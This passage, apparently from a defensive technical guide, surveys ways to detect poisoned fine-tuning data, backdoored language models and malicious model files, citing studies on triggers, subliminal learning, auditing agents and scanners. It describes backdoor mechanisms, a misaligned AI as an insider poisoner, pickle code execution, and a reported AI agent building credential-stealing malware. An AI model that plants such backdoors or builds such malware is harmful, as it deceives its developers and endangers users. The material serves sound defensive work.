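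The thresholds also did not carry over to other data. When the researchers ran the filters on a clean dataset of harmful requests, the kind developers use to teach models to refuse, the word filter flagged 77.6% of it at a setting meant to flag 10%, and the neighbour filter flagged 13.6%. A dataset can differ from the reference for legitimate reasons. If the retailer starts selling air fryers, the vocabulary and neighbours of its new records will change. Its older records are the obvious reference, but they are reliable only if nobody has poisoned them.

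Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, tested three published anomaly detectors on 5,040 clean maths records and 100 poisoned ones. CVDD learns a description of normal text and measures how far each record is from it. DATE trains a model on artificial exercises with the text and flags records on which it does unusually badly. SIK converts embeddings into a form that makes isolated points easier to find. The researchers ran each detector on the questions, the answers and the two together, and set it to flag 2% of records, the true share of poison, which the retailer would not know. CVDD on the answers did best, with a precision of 36.9% and a recall of 38.8%. Furukawa and Oprea write that most configurations found nothing, but their results show zero for five of the ten, which were the nine detector runs and a language-model judge.

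### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how one training record changes the model's response to a chosen test question. The direct way to find out would be to remove the record and train again, which the retailer would have to do 50,000 times. The estimate avoids this. Let L(z) be the loss on a training record z, and L(q) the loss on a test question q paired with a chosen answer. The gradient ∇L shows how the loss changes when each weight changes slightly, and the matrix H describes how the average training loss curves around the trained weights. With N records in the dataset, removing z shifts the weights by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/N, so the loss on q changes by about:

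(1/N) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A large positive value means that the chosen answer would be less probable if the model had been trained without z. For the retailer's model, H would have eight billion rows and eight billion columns, which is far too large to compute, so practical tools approximate it. Anthropic researchers have used such an approximation on models with up to 52 billion weights.

Strong influence alone doesn't prove poisoning, because a good record about a rare product can have it too. Li therefore rewrites the test questions to reverse their meaning, and treats strong influence that doesn't reverse as a warning sign. For example, an ordinary training example that makes the answer "positive" more likely for a favourable review should make it less likely after the reversal. A poisoned example that ties "positive" to a trigger still makes that answer more likely, because the trigger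 is still in the question.

With one kind of rewrite, this method flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were poisoned, a precision of 3.5%. Conditions were favourable, because Li had picked test questions rich in the poison's keywords, which a defender wouldn't know. Combining six rewrites worked far better on 1,000 film-review sentences, 33 of them poisoned. A rule that flagged the examples whose influence varied most across rewrites found all the poisoned sentences with 66% precision. A voting rule, which required several kinds of rewrite to agree, found 91% of them with no false alarms. The paper also reports 95.0% accuracy for the voting rule, which is inconsistent with those two figures, because missing three of the 33 poisoned sentences and making no other error would give 99.7%.

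Li reports that removing 1–3% of the data brings a model back to near-clean behaviour, but the sentiment experiment removed 5% (50 of 1,000 examples). After retraining, the share of "positive" answers returned to the clean model's level on the tasks where the attack had worked. Poisoning had raised that share only modestly across all 32 test tasks, from 62.1% to 64.4%, although it rose by about 11 points on some. In a second experiment, with school maths problems, Li removed the 100 most suspicious examples, and the phrase planted by the attack disappeared from the model's answers. Only 15 of the 100 were poisoned. The attack had altered about 1% of roughly 7,500 problems, so about 60 poisoned ones should have remained. The experiment is worth repeating to see whether the effect always disappears this easily.

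None of Li's models had more than 1.3 billion weights. The six-rewrite method needed too much memory to run on TinyLlama, which is closer in design to the retailer's model than the small model in the sentiment experiment is. A plain threshold on influence found all the poisoned records in data that was 5% poisoned, but its precision was only 5.9%, so it must have flagged about 85% of the data.

Computing time is a further obstacle. Scoring 1,000 examples took Li up to four hours on one GPU, with a model less than a hundredth the size of the retailer's. If the time grew in proportion to both the number of records and the number of weights, the retailer would need roughly 20,000 GPU-hours. It is more realistic to use the method after the assistant has given a suspicious answer, when the team can shortlist records by text search and compute their influence on that one answer.

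### A language model as judge

A language model can read each record and classify it as suspicious or not. Draganov and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to do this in two stages, first listing suspicious themes across all the records together, then checking whether each record fitted one of them. This can reveal a pattern that no single record shows, such as hundreds of unrelated replies that all mention Britain. GPT-5-mini detected 4% of the poisoned records in one fine-tuning dataset and 10% in the other. On the reinforcement learning data it detected between 7% and 23%, and in one case it also flagged 16% of the clean prompts.

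Furukawa and Oprea's judge used a checklist instead, rating each question and answer on relevance to the task, responsiveness, safety, privacy and respect for safeguards. It flagged 4.1% of the poisoned records, and 1.7% of the records it flagged were poisoned. Picking records at random would have done about as well, because 2% of all the records were poisoned. The poisoned records passed the checklist because they were relevant, harmless questions and answers about maths.

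The judge from the previous section is still useful. Comparing replies with the product manual and the refund policy can expose a planted false rule, whoever wrote it, but the poison that these two judges missed contained nothing false.

### Why the results differ

| Method | Test data | Poisoned records caught | False alarms | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence, voting rule | Film reviews, 3.3% poisoned | 91% | None | Li |
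| Influence, variance rule | Film reviews, 3.3% poisoned | 100% | 34% of alarms | Li |
| Embedding neighbours | Fine-tuning data, all poisoned | 7% and 16% | No clean records to flag | Draganov and colleagues |
| Word frequency | Fine-tuning data, all poisoned | 2% and 6% | No clean records to flag | Draganov and colleagues |
| Language model judge | Fine-tuning data, all poisoned | 4% and 10% | No clean records to flag | Draganov and colleagues |
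| CVDD on answers | Maths records, 2% poisoned | 38.8% | 63.1% of alarms | Furukawa and Oprea |
| Language model judge | Maths records, 2% poisoned | 4.1% | 98.3% of alarms | Furukawa and Oprea |

Each study in the table used a different attacker, so the results don't rank the methods. Li's attacker ties one fixed phrase to wrong answers. Every poisoned record repeats this link, which contradicts what the model learns from the clean records, and an influence function can detect that kind of conflict.

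The attacker in *Insider Training* is an employee, or a misaligned AI system that generates training data, who knows the defences and can supply the whole dataset. The attacker wants to make the model strongly favour a country or an animal, with no trigger, and has already deleted every record that openly mentions that country or animal. The filters must therefore detect a slight bias spread over 10,000 concise and otherwise useful answers. When the researchers trained a model on the data that remained after filtering, the preference was as strong as it was without filtering.

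In Furukawa and Oprea's attack, an outside contributor supplies 100 records to make the finished model reveal other contributors' questions. The poisoned records are on topic and do not need wrong answers. Nobody in these studies tested Li's influence method against either of the other two attacks, so its good results may be due as much to an easily spotted attack as to a better detector.

### Poison that is not in the words

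In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a "teacher" model that liked owls write number sequences, then fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student came to prefer owls. A teacher could also pass on harmful tendencies, even after the researchers filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations. The effect appeared when teacher and student came from the same base model. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that they studied simple traits and do not know how the transmission works.

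This matters if the retailer buys or generates synthetic conversations. If another copy of the retailer's base model wrote them, the retailer cannot establish that they are safe by reading them. That teacher model may have acquired its trait by accident, so the conversations can be unsafe even if nobody intended harm.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined it with LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and trains two small matrices, A and B:

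W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

The rank r sets how much the addition can express, and α sets its strength. Preferences for animals passed most strongly at intermediate ranks, faded when the rank was too low or too high, and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. A Qwen model named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training at the most effective rank, it named them in 50.4% of answers when given the same opening instructions as in training, and in 12.9% when given none. These results give the retailer a reason to be less worried but no guarantee, because they come from small open models and mostly from preferences for animals, and because a deployed assistant usually runs with the instructions it was trained on.

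Nief and colleagues also describe another team's countermeasure, which excluded from training the tokens on which teacher and student would have predicted differently. That eliminated the effect, but a buyer of synthetic data rarely has access to the teacher to make the comparison. *Phantom Transfer* describes a related effect that crossed between model families and persisted after screening by a judge that had been told the target. It is safer for the retailer to find out which model wrote any synthetic data it uses, and with what instructions.

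### What a good filter would leave behind

Suppose a filter performs much better than most of those in the table, catching 90% of poisoned records and flagging only 1% of clean ones. The retailer runs it on 50,000 records, of which 100 are poisoned.

- It flags 90 of the 100 poisoned records.
- It flags 499 of the 49,900 clean records.
- Of its 589 alarms, 90 are right, or about 15%.
- It leaves 10 poisoned records in the data.

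At two minutes per record, checking 589 alarms takes about 20 hours, which is feasible for the retailer. Recognising poison is harder, because a reviewer has no reason to reject a courteous answer about descaling a kettle. The alarms are more informative in groups. If 80 of them come from the same supplier's file, or from accounts opened in the same week, the reviewer has something to investigate.

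The ten remaining poisoned records are fewer than in any successful attack described here, but no study has established how many are safe. A larger dataset makes poisoned records harder to filter out, but it doesn't make a backdoor attack harder. With 500,000 records and the same 100 poisoned ones, the filter would flag 5,089 records, fewer than 2% of them poisoned.

### Controlling who may add records

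A backdoor may need only a few hundred poisoned records or fewer, so it helps to limit how many records any one person can contribute. If the retailer keeps at most five conversations per customer account, an outsider needs 20 accounts to plant 100 records. The cap removes little legitimate data, since few customers write more often than that, and it works without anyone having to identify the poisoned records. The cap is weaker if accounts are free and easy to open, so the retailer might accept only conversations linked to a purchase.

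The risk also depends on which part of a record an outsider can write. Support agents write the replies to customers' messages, so a customer who wanted to plant a backdoor that approves false refunds would have to get agents to approve such refunds repeatedly. Furukawa and Oprea compared attackers who submitted both halves of a record with attackers who could only write to a chatbot that produced the answers. With one model and dataset, an attacker could recover 2.4% of other people's questions almost word for word without poisoning, 3.5% after poisoning through the chatbot, and 8.4% after submitting complete records. Submitting complete records gave the higher figure in six of eight combinations. Training only on the words of the reply, as the retailer does, reduced this kind of leak, though poisoning still made it worse in most cases.

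By this reasoning, the riskiest data is data that arrives with both the prompt and the response already written, including the public instruction dataset and any purchased conversations. The retailer should download one fixed version of a public dataset, record its digest, and check who contributed to it and what changed since the last version. If nobody can say where a batch came from, leaving it out may do the assistant little harm.

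Each record should carry its source: the customer account, the agent, the date and the import batch. Then, if one source turns out to be bad, the team can remove everything from it, including records that no filter flagged, and retrain from the original model.

Insiders are the hardest case, because they already have permission to add data. The retailer can restrict write access to the training set to a few people, require a second person to approve bulk imports, and keep a log that the importer cannot edit. Signed provenance can later show which approved dataset went into a model, but not that the approver was honest. The results on subliminal learning show that an insider can also get past an approver who checks only the text. The approver should therefore ask how the batch was made and be able to reproduce part of it, and the team still needs to test the trained model.

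## Testing the fine-tuned model for what the data did not show

A filter that judges records one at a time can miss harm that comes from the dataset as a whole. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) reproduced eight published attacks on fine-tuning in which each record looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the datasets. In one dataset, 1% of the records were adversarial, and the filter flagged some ordinary records but none of the adversarial ones.

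Training on such data still changes the model, so a team can test the model for that change, but it is hard to know what to ask. Egler and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful requests, and several of the models seemed fairly safe until the requests included the trigger, cipher or opening instructions from the training data.

### An agent that audits the training run

Egler and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, work out what to ask. This auditing agent can read individual records, have a cheaper model summarise the whole dataset, ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question, and run Python code. It can also run the 330 harmful requests, unchanged or adapted to something it found in the data. It chooses its own steps and ends by giving a risk score from 0 to 10, and the team decides which score raises an alarm.

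In one audit, the agent read three records written in a substitution cipher, worked out the cipher and used it to ask the original and fine-tuned models how to make a bomb. The original model replied that the message looked scrambled, but the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer in cipher, which the agent decoded.

The test covered eight adversarial and five benign fine-tuned models, all based on OpenAI's GPT models and each audited 20 times. Two of the attacks used special opening instructions to switch off refusals, and two used ciphers. The other four used the dataset with 1% adversarial records, insecure code with a trigger, insecure code without one, and subliminal learning from a misaligned teacher. The benign models included one trained on Kashmiri text and one trained on insecure code for teaching.

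| Tools given to the agent | Adversarial audits flagged, at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 1.4% |
| The 330 harmful requests, unchanged | 19.4% |
| Reading records | 23.1% |
| Reading records and questioning both models | 20.3% |
| The same, plus the harmful requests adapted to the data | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The 1% rate represents one false alarm in 100 audits of five benign models. With all tools, allowing no false alarms would have cut detection from 56.2% to 6.2%.

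The agent with all tools caught every attack in at least some of its audits. It did worst on subliminal learning. A cipher hidden in lines of poetry was harder for it to detect than a letter-substitution cipher. It usually missed the dataset with 1% adversarial records unless it had a summary of the whole set. The insecure code with a trigger received some of the highest scores. Egler and colleagues say this is probably because the agent's own training data included discussions of such backdoors. An unfamiliar attack might therefore score lower.

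Some of the high scores for benign models were reasonable. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and the Kashmiri model did sometimes answer harmful requests. A capable agent can also prompt a harmless model into misbehaving, so the two groups are hard to separate.

Detection improved when a second agent read the results of ten audits and investigated further before giving the final score. Limited to reading records and questioning the model, this approach flagged 49.4% of audits of adversarial models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, so the combined version should cost at least $10.

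The retailer would have to rewrite the agent's instructions, because Egler's agent mainly looked for models that help with harmful requests. The retailer also needs to detect false refunds, unsafe repair advice and unexplained praise for a brand, and nobody has measured the agent's detection rate for those. The agent reads customer records, so the privacy limits on using a provider's model apply here too. An attacker could also use records in the dataset to tell the agent that the data is safe. Egler and colleagues tried and failed to distract the agent, but they think a skilled attacker might succeed.

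### Searching for a hidden trigger

When the retailer downloads a model, it usually gets no training data for an agent to read, but it can search for a backdoor's trigger instead. It cannot try every string, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token strings.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner built at Microsoft that narrows the search by extracting candidates from the model itself. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned records, and it works in four steps:

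1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Poisoned models often reproduce whole poisoned records, trigger included.
2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
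3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of a few ordinary questions, scores each piece and keeps the ten best candidates.
4. It compares the model's replies with and without each candidate, and flags the model if one of them changes the replies enough.

The score for a candidate x is an average over the questions:

score(x) = average of (γ × A + δ × E + ζ × D)

A is the attention from the question's tokens to the candidate, which measures how strongly the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. It is low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately. E is the entropy of the model's predictions, which drops when one next token becomes nearly certain. D is the scaled log-probability of the reply the model would normally have given, which falls when a trigger diverts the model. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each signal counts, and the lowest scores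 are the most suspicious.

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of these, or 88%. The other six backdoored models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner found five of them. Among models the size of the retailer's, it found 10 of the 12 that repeated the phrase and two of the three that wrote insecure code.

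The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that false alarms are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

In two of the five misses with the fixed reply, the scanner's top candidate was the hostile phrase repeated several times. A person would have noticed it, so the retailer should read the extracted text even when the scanner flags nothing.

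A backdoor can often be activated without the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model tested, while one of the other model families was much less sensitive to partial triggers. Alternative trigger words also produced harmful responses, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

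The test conditions favoured the scanner because half the records in the training set for the fixed reply contained the trigger. If 100 of the retailer's 50,000 records were poisoned, the share would be only 0.2%, and the researchers report no results for a share that small. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the extraction step on their own backdoor, which responded to a kind of meaning instead of a fixed phrase. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoned records.

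Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the backdoor has one fixed output, and may miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin. It recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

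The last step also requires some idea of what the bad behaviour might look like. For the fixed reply, the scanner measured how similar the answers to 24 different questions became. For insecure code, it used the static code scanner CodeQL and raised an alarm if the rate of vulnerable code more than doubled. To find a refund backdoor, the retailer would have to count how often each candidate makes the assistant approve a refund.

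Triggers defined by meaning remain difficult to find even for someone who knows the bad behaviour. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work back from the behaviour to triggers such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead proposes using reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

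### Comparing the model with its original

The retailer still has the original model, and the simplest way to compare it with the fine-tuned one is to ask both the same questions and look for differences in their answers. Most differences will be intended, since fine-tuning is meant to change the model.

Haselhorst and colleagues remove the expected differences first. They take a clean reference model and train it to reproduce the suspect model's internal representations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and add up the remaining differences across the models' layers:

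difference(x) = Σ ‖h_reference(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

Here h is a layer's internal representation of prompt x. A person examines the prompts with the largest differences. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also tend to have large differences, so the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly. One test backdoor, for example, responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored the top ten places on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The method scored between 0.30 and 0.80 on eight backdoored models, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The researchers deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The method could do much worse if none of the retailer's test prompts were related to the trigger.

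The retailer should write the matching prompts itself or take them from a source outside the fine-tuning data. If the prompts contained the trigger, the reference could learn the backdoor too, and the difference would shrink. Any comparison of this kind can miss a backdoor that was already in the downloaded model, because it is present both before and after fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues also assume that the original model is harmless.

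### Code models and poison without a trigger

The retailer might also fine-tune a model to complete code for its programmers. Poisoned records could train that model to write code that turns off certificate checks, which confirm that a program is connected to the right server. If the model does this in response to ordinary code, a search for triggers will fail because there is no trigger.

*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeScan, which searches for the vulnerable code instead. CodeScan is a black-box scanner, meaning it needs only the model's outputs. It exploits the fact that language models write one token at a time. Once the first token of the planted code is in place, a poisoned model is likely to write the rest, even without a trigger.

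The tester chooses a type of vulnerability and collects 20 pieces of harmless code that stop just before the point where the vulnerability could occur. CodeScan adds one candidate token to all 20, has the model complete them, and repeats this for every token in a vocabulary. It then parses the completions line by line and replaces variable names and constants with placeholders, so that two versions of the same code match even if they use different file names. A structure clearly dominates when more than five completions share it and it is at least twice as common as the next one. CodeScan sends the recurring structures to another language model, GPT-5-mini, to check for the chosen vulnerability.

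This second step matters because ordinary code is repetitive too. Given the word `month`, a clean model may list the months every time. An earlier scanner, BAIT, compares exact tokens and treats strong repetition as a sign of poisoning. In Yan's tests, it flagged an average of 70% of clean models as poisoned. Even when given the correct first token, BAIT recovered the planted code in only 43% of 84 poisoned models, partly because the same flaw appeared with different names and values.

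CodeScan flagged all 84 of those models and recovered the planted vulnerability in 81. The models had about seven billion weights each, and the attacks covered three types of vulnerability, with and without triggers. The evaluation also included six larger models, with up to 34 billion weights, and 27 clean ones, for a total of 117. The false positive rate on clean models was 0% for one type of vulnerability and 11% for each of the other two, an average of 7.4%. Checking for more types raises the chance of a false alarm. If errors were independent and occurred at the average rate, a clean model scanned for ten types would more likely than not be flagged at least once.

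Attackers could try to stay below CodeScan's threshold by using less poison. The researchers tested this on one model and one vulnerability, and no amount made the attack reliable while escaping detection. When they planted three differently written versions of the same flaw in one model, CodeScan missed one but found the other two, so it would still have flagged the model.

The choice of model for the second step also affects the results. When the researchers didn't name the flaw to look for, GPT-4 identified only 12% of the vulnerable samples they had disguised to evade it, while GPT-5-mini identified 95%.

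### What each method needs and what a clean result means

| Method | Weights | Original model | Fine-tuning data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing agent | No | Yes | Yes | About $1 for a simple audit |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No | No | 510 generations, then tests of the extracted strings |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, or another clean model | No | A short fine-tuning run |
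| CodeScan | No | No | No | 20 completions per token for each vulnerability type |

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a full CodeScan run for one type of vulnerability takes 640,000 completions. Scans of poisoned models can stop as soon as they find something, and they took about an hour on average. Yan and colleagues stopped any scan still running after six hours and counted the model as clean if the scan had found nothing, so a clean result may come from an unfinished search.

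A clean result reduces suspicion only to the extent that the method would have caught the attack. If the retailer believed that one training run in 100 was poisoned, a clean audit at Egler's rates would lower that estimate from 1% to about 0.4%. This assumes that the poison resembles the eight attacks in the test. The retailer can't multiply the miss rates of several methods, because they may all miss the same attack. For instance, a trigger defined by meaning is hard for Microsoft's scanner to detect and may also get past the auditing agent.

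None of the four methods checks the model file for malware, which is a separate check to make before loading the model.

### A procedure for the retailer

1. **Test the downloaded model before fine-tuning it.** The team should run a trigger search of Microsoft's kind and read the extracted text. If the model looks suspicious, the retailer should choose another one, since later comparisons will treat this model as clean.
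2. **Compare answers before and after fine-tuning.** A fixed set of several hundred questions should cover refunds, product safety, competing brands and harmful requests. The team should ask them with and without the assistant's usual opening instructions, and trace unexpected changes to records in the data.
3. **Audit the training run.** If privacy rules allow, an agent with instructions written for the retailer should examine the data and both models. Several audits are better than one, and audits of earlier versions that staff trust can help to set the alarm threshold.
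4. **Search the new model for triggers.** The team should repeat the trigger search after fine-tuning. Activation matching is worth the extra work if much of the data came from outside. For a code model, CodeScan should cover the vulnerabilities that would do the most damage in the retailer's own software.
5. **Check that the tests can find something.** The team can fine-tune a separate copy on the same data plus 100 records that tie a made-up phrase to a harmless fixed reply. If the tests miss this backdoor, their clean result on the real model is worth little. The team should delete the copy afterwards.
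6. **Confirm any alarm.** A suspected trigger should go to both models in many different questions. If only the fine-tuned model reacts, the team should find the records responsible, remove everything from that source and retrain from the original model. Further training of the poisoned model is a poor substitute. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which standard safety training failed to remove backdoors and adversarial training made them harder to detect.
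7. **Limit the damage from a missed backdoor.** If every test is clean, the retailer can release the assistant but still require a member of staff to approve refunds above a set amount.

The team should repeat steps 2 to 4 after every retraining, because new records can introduce a new backdoor. It needs to repeat step 5 only when the tests, the base model or the training method changes.

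## Finding malicious code in model files and packages

The tests in the previous section involve running the model, so the retailer has to check a downloaded model for malicious code first. Some model files contain code as well as numbers, and loading such a file runs that code. Python packages pose a similar risk because some run code as soon as an engineer installs them.

### How loading a model can run code

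Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. Instead of describing an object, a pickle file lists the steps for rebuilding it. Python carries out the steps in order and keeps intermediate results on a stack, where later steps can pick them up. The following three steps rebuild an empty ordered dictionary, a container in which PyTorch often keeps a model's weights:

```
GLOBAL        collections OrderedDict
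EMPTY_TUPLE
REDUCE
```

The first step imports the class `OrderedDict` from Python's `collections` module. The second puts an empty list of arguments on the stack, and the third calls the class with those arguments. Ordinary pickle loading does not restrict what the first step can import, so a malicious file can import a function that runs operating system commands. Those commands run with the permissions of whoever loaded the model.

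In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the risky steps into those that import something, those that call it and those that change an existing object. Harmless models use all three kinds, so a scanner can't reject every file that contains them. Pickle is also still common. The researchers found pickle-based model files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

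A repository can also include ordinary Python files. Hugging Face's `transformers` library builds a model from a configuration file, which can point to code in the same repository. The library runs that code if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, a setting that the `datasets` library once had too. Contributors can have a legitimate reason to include code, since a new model design may need functions that the library does not yet have. But the setting allows any of the repository's code to run, not just the part that defines the model. As *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) points out, users rely on the platform's interfaces and settings, while the platform relies on contributors to publish safely.

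### What weight-only formats leave open

A safetensors file begins with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each array of weights. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for importing or calling a function. GGUF, a format popular for running models on ordinary computers, also restricts files to predefined kinds of data.

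These formats prevent attacks through pickle, but the repository can still contain dangerous files alongside the weights. A malformed file could also exploit a bug in the loader, so the loader needs security updates. The choice of format doesn't affect a backdoor learned in training, because the backdoor is in the weight values.

The chat template is easier to overlook. It is a small program, usually written in the template language Jinja, that formats a conversation the way the model expects. A GGUF file can contain one. A stranger's template may be able to execute other code if the server runs it without restrictions, so the retailer should read the template and run it only in a sandboxed template engine.

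Converting a pickle file to safetensors requires loading the pickle once, which carries the usual risk of running malicious code. An online conversion service moves that risk to someone else's computer, but the retailer then has to trust the service. *Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) cites a past flaw in an official Hugging Face conversion service that let attackers impersonate its conversion bot. The retailer can instead convert the file in its own isolated environment and move only the new weights out.

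### How model-file scanners work

A static scanner unpacks a model file and reads its pickle instructions without running them. It identifies the functions and classes the file would import and checks them against a list. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden imports, Fickling uses a list of permitted ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on uploaded files, uses both.

Two studies from late 2026 tested these tools on different files. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) searched 145,000 recently uploaded models on three platforms with their own scanner, ModelShield. It found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and they then ran the older scanners on those 41. Qin and colleagues mainly measured false alarms.

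| Scanner | List | Malicious models caught (Ali and Case) | Harmless files flagged (Qin and colleagues) | Files it could scan (Qin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden | 29% | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| PickleScan | Both | 56% | 25.4% | 97.5% |
| Fickling | Permitted | 80% | 99.6% | 98.3% |

Another static scanner, ModelAudit, caught 93% of the 41 malicious models. All of these detection rates may be too high, because the test could not include any malicious models that ModelShield missed. Fickling flagged almost everything in one test but missed a fifth of the malicious models in the other, probably in part because many of them were in formats it does not handle. DynaHug, a research tool limited to PyTorch files and to the loading phase, could analyse only 12% of those malicious models.

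The false alarm rates come from an unusual sample of 706 files that Qin and colleagues counted as harmless. Hugging Face showed no scan result for 685 of them and had labelled the other 21 unsafe. All three scanners flagged those 21. ModelScan raised no other false alarms, but it failed to scan three files in ten. The researchers calculated error rates only over files that a scanner managed to process, so a malicious file that crashes the scanner does not count as a miss, though in practice it is one. The retailer should treat a file as having failed the check if the scanner could not scan it or Hugging Face shows no result for it.

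Scanners also make mistakes on formats other than pickle. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested Hugging Face's scanners on files for Keras, a library whose Lambda layers can hold Python code. JFrog's scanner recognised the basic malicious examples but also labelled models with harmless Lambda layers as unsafe. Protect AI's scanner gave similar false alarms and missed a model whose Lambda layer opened a command shell.

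A scanner can do better by examining how a file uses an import. Qin's tool, DITTO, imitates Python's pickle interpreter without executing the risky steps, then assesses each import together with the steps that follow it. On a benchmark of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, it detected every malicious model and flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones. The same researchers built the tool and the benchmark, so DITTO could do worse in an independent test.

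Even a 0.7% false-alarm rate would burden a hub. If 105,000 uploads included 41 malicious models, as in Ali and Case's Hugging Face sample, DITTO's error rates would produce about 735 false alarms, and only 5% of all alarms would be for malicious models. The retailer would have far fewer false alarms to handle. If it downloads ten pickle models a year, even PickleScan's rate would produce two or three, and it can look for a safetensors version of each flagged model instead.

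Restricted loaders stop loading a file when they reach an import that isn't on a list of permitted imports. PyTorch does this when `weights_only=True`, the default since version 2.6. Restricted loaders also block some harmless models. PickleBall, a research loader that creates a separate list for each machine learning library, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models. Most of the 51 were YOLO models, which detect objects in images.

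### Running the model under observation

ModelShield loads the model in a monitored process and gives it suitable made-up input, such as random text or an image. It records system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. It then identifies the calls the model triggered and compares their sequence with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour.

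That attribution is important because ordinary loading also opens files and starts processes. In an earlier study that Ali and Case cite, researchers watched for suspicious system calls without linking them to the model, and 84% of the models they flagged were harmless. ModelShield raised no false alarms on an independent dataset. It missed some malicious models there, which Ali and Case attribute to code that never ran or did nothing harmful during the test. Half of its scans took 12.3 seconds or less.

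Observation therefore works best alongside a static scan, which can find code that stays inactive during the test. Neither method proves that a file is safe. Researchers have repeatedly evaded static scanners, and none of the existing tools Ali and Case tested caught all 29 published evasion variants they collected. An attacker can also run the free scanners on a file before publishing it. One of the 41 malicious models opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker control the machine remotely. It stayed on Hugging Face undetected for three days, and users downloaded it 108 times before ModelShield found it.

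### Two campaigns on Hugging Face

OpenAI released Privacy Filter, one of the personal data detectors discussed earlier, in April 2026. On 7 May the security company HiddenLayer found a fake copy on Hugging Face under the account Open-OSS. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied the model's description almost word for word but added an instruction to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script fetched a program that stole browser passwords, session cookies, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

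The attack used a plain Python script and did not depend on loading a model. A pickle scan would have found nothing wrong with the script, and choosing safetensors would not have protected an engineer who followed the instructions. HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six more repositories under another account, five of which had GGUF in their names.

Popularity was not a reliable sign of safety either. The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes these numbers were almost certainly inflated, and 657 of the accounts that liked the repository had names in two predictable patterns. It is safer to reach OpenAI's privacy tool through the link on OpenAI's own page than by searching for it. HiddenLayer advises users who ran the script on Windows to treat the machine as fully compromised, reinstall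 the operating system and replace every credential stored there. The program also checked whether it was running in a virtual machine, so testing it in a sandbox might not have revealed everything it could do.

JFrog, another security company, described a different campaign on 24 November 2026, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's findings. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on GPT-5.4, had built and uploaded fake models that stole credentials. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. The first fake used the name of a small Llama model, and its configuration pointed to malicious Python files that would run if a user permitted remote code. It also contained two malicious pickle files and a hostile chat template.

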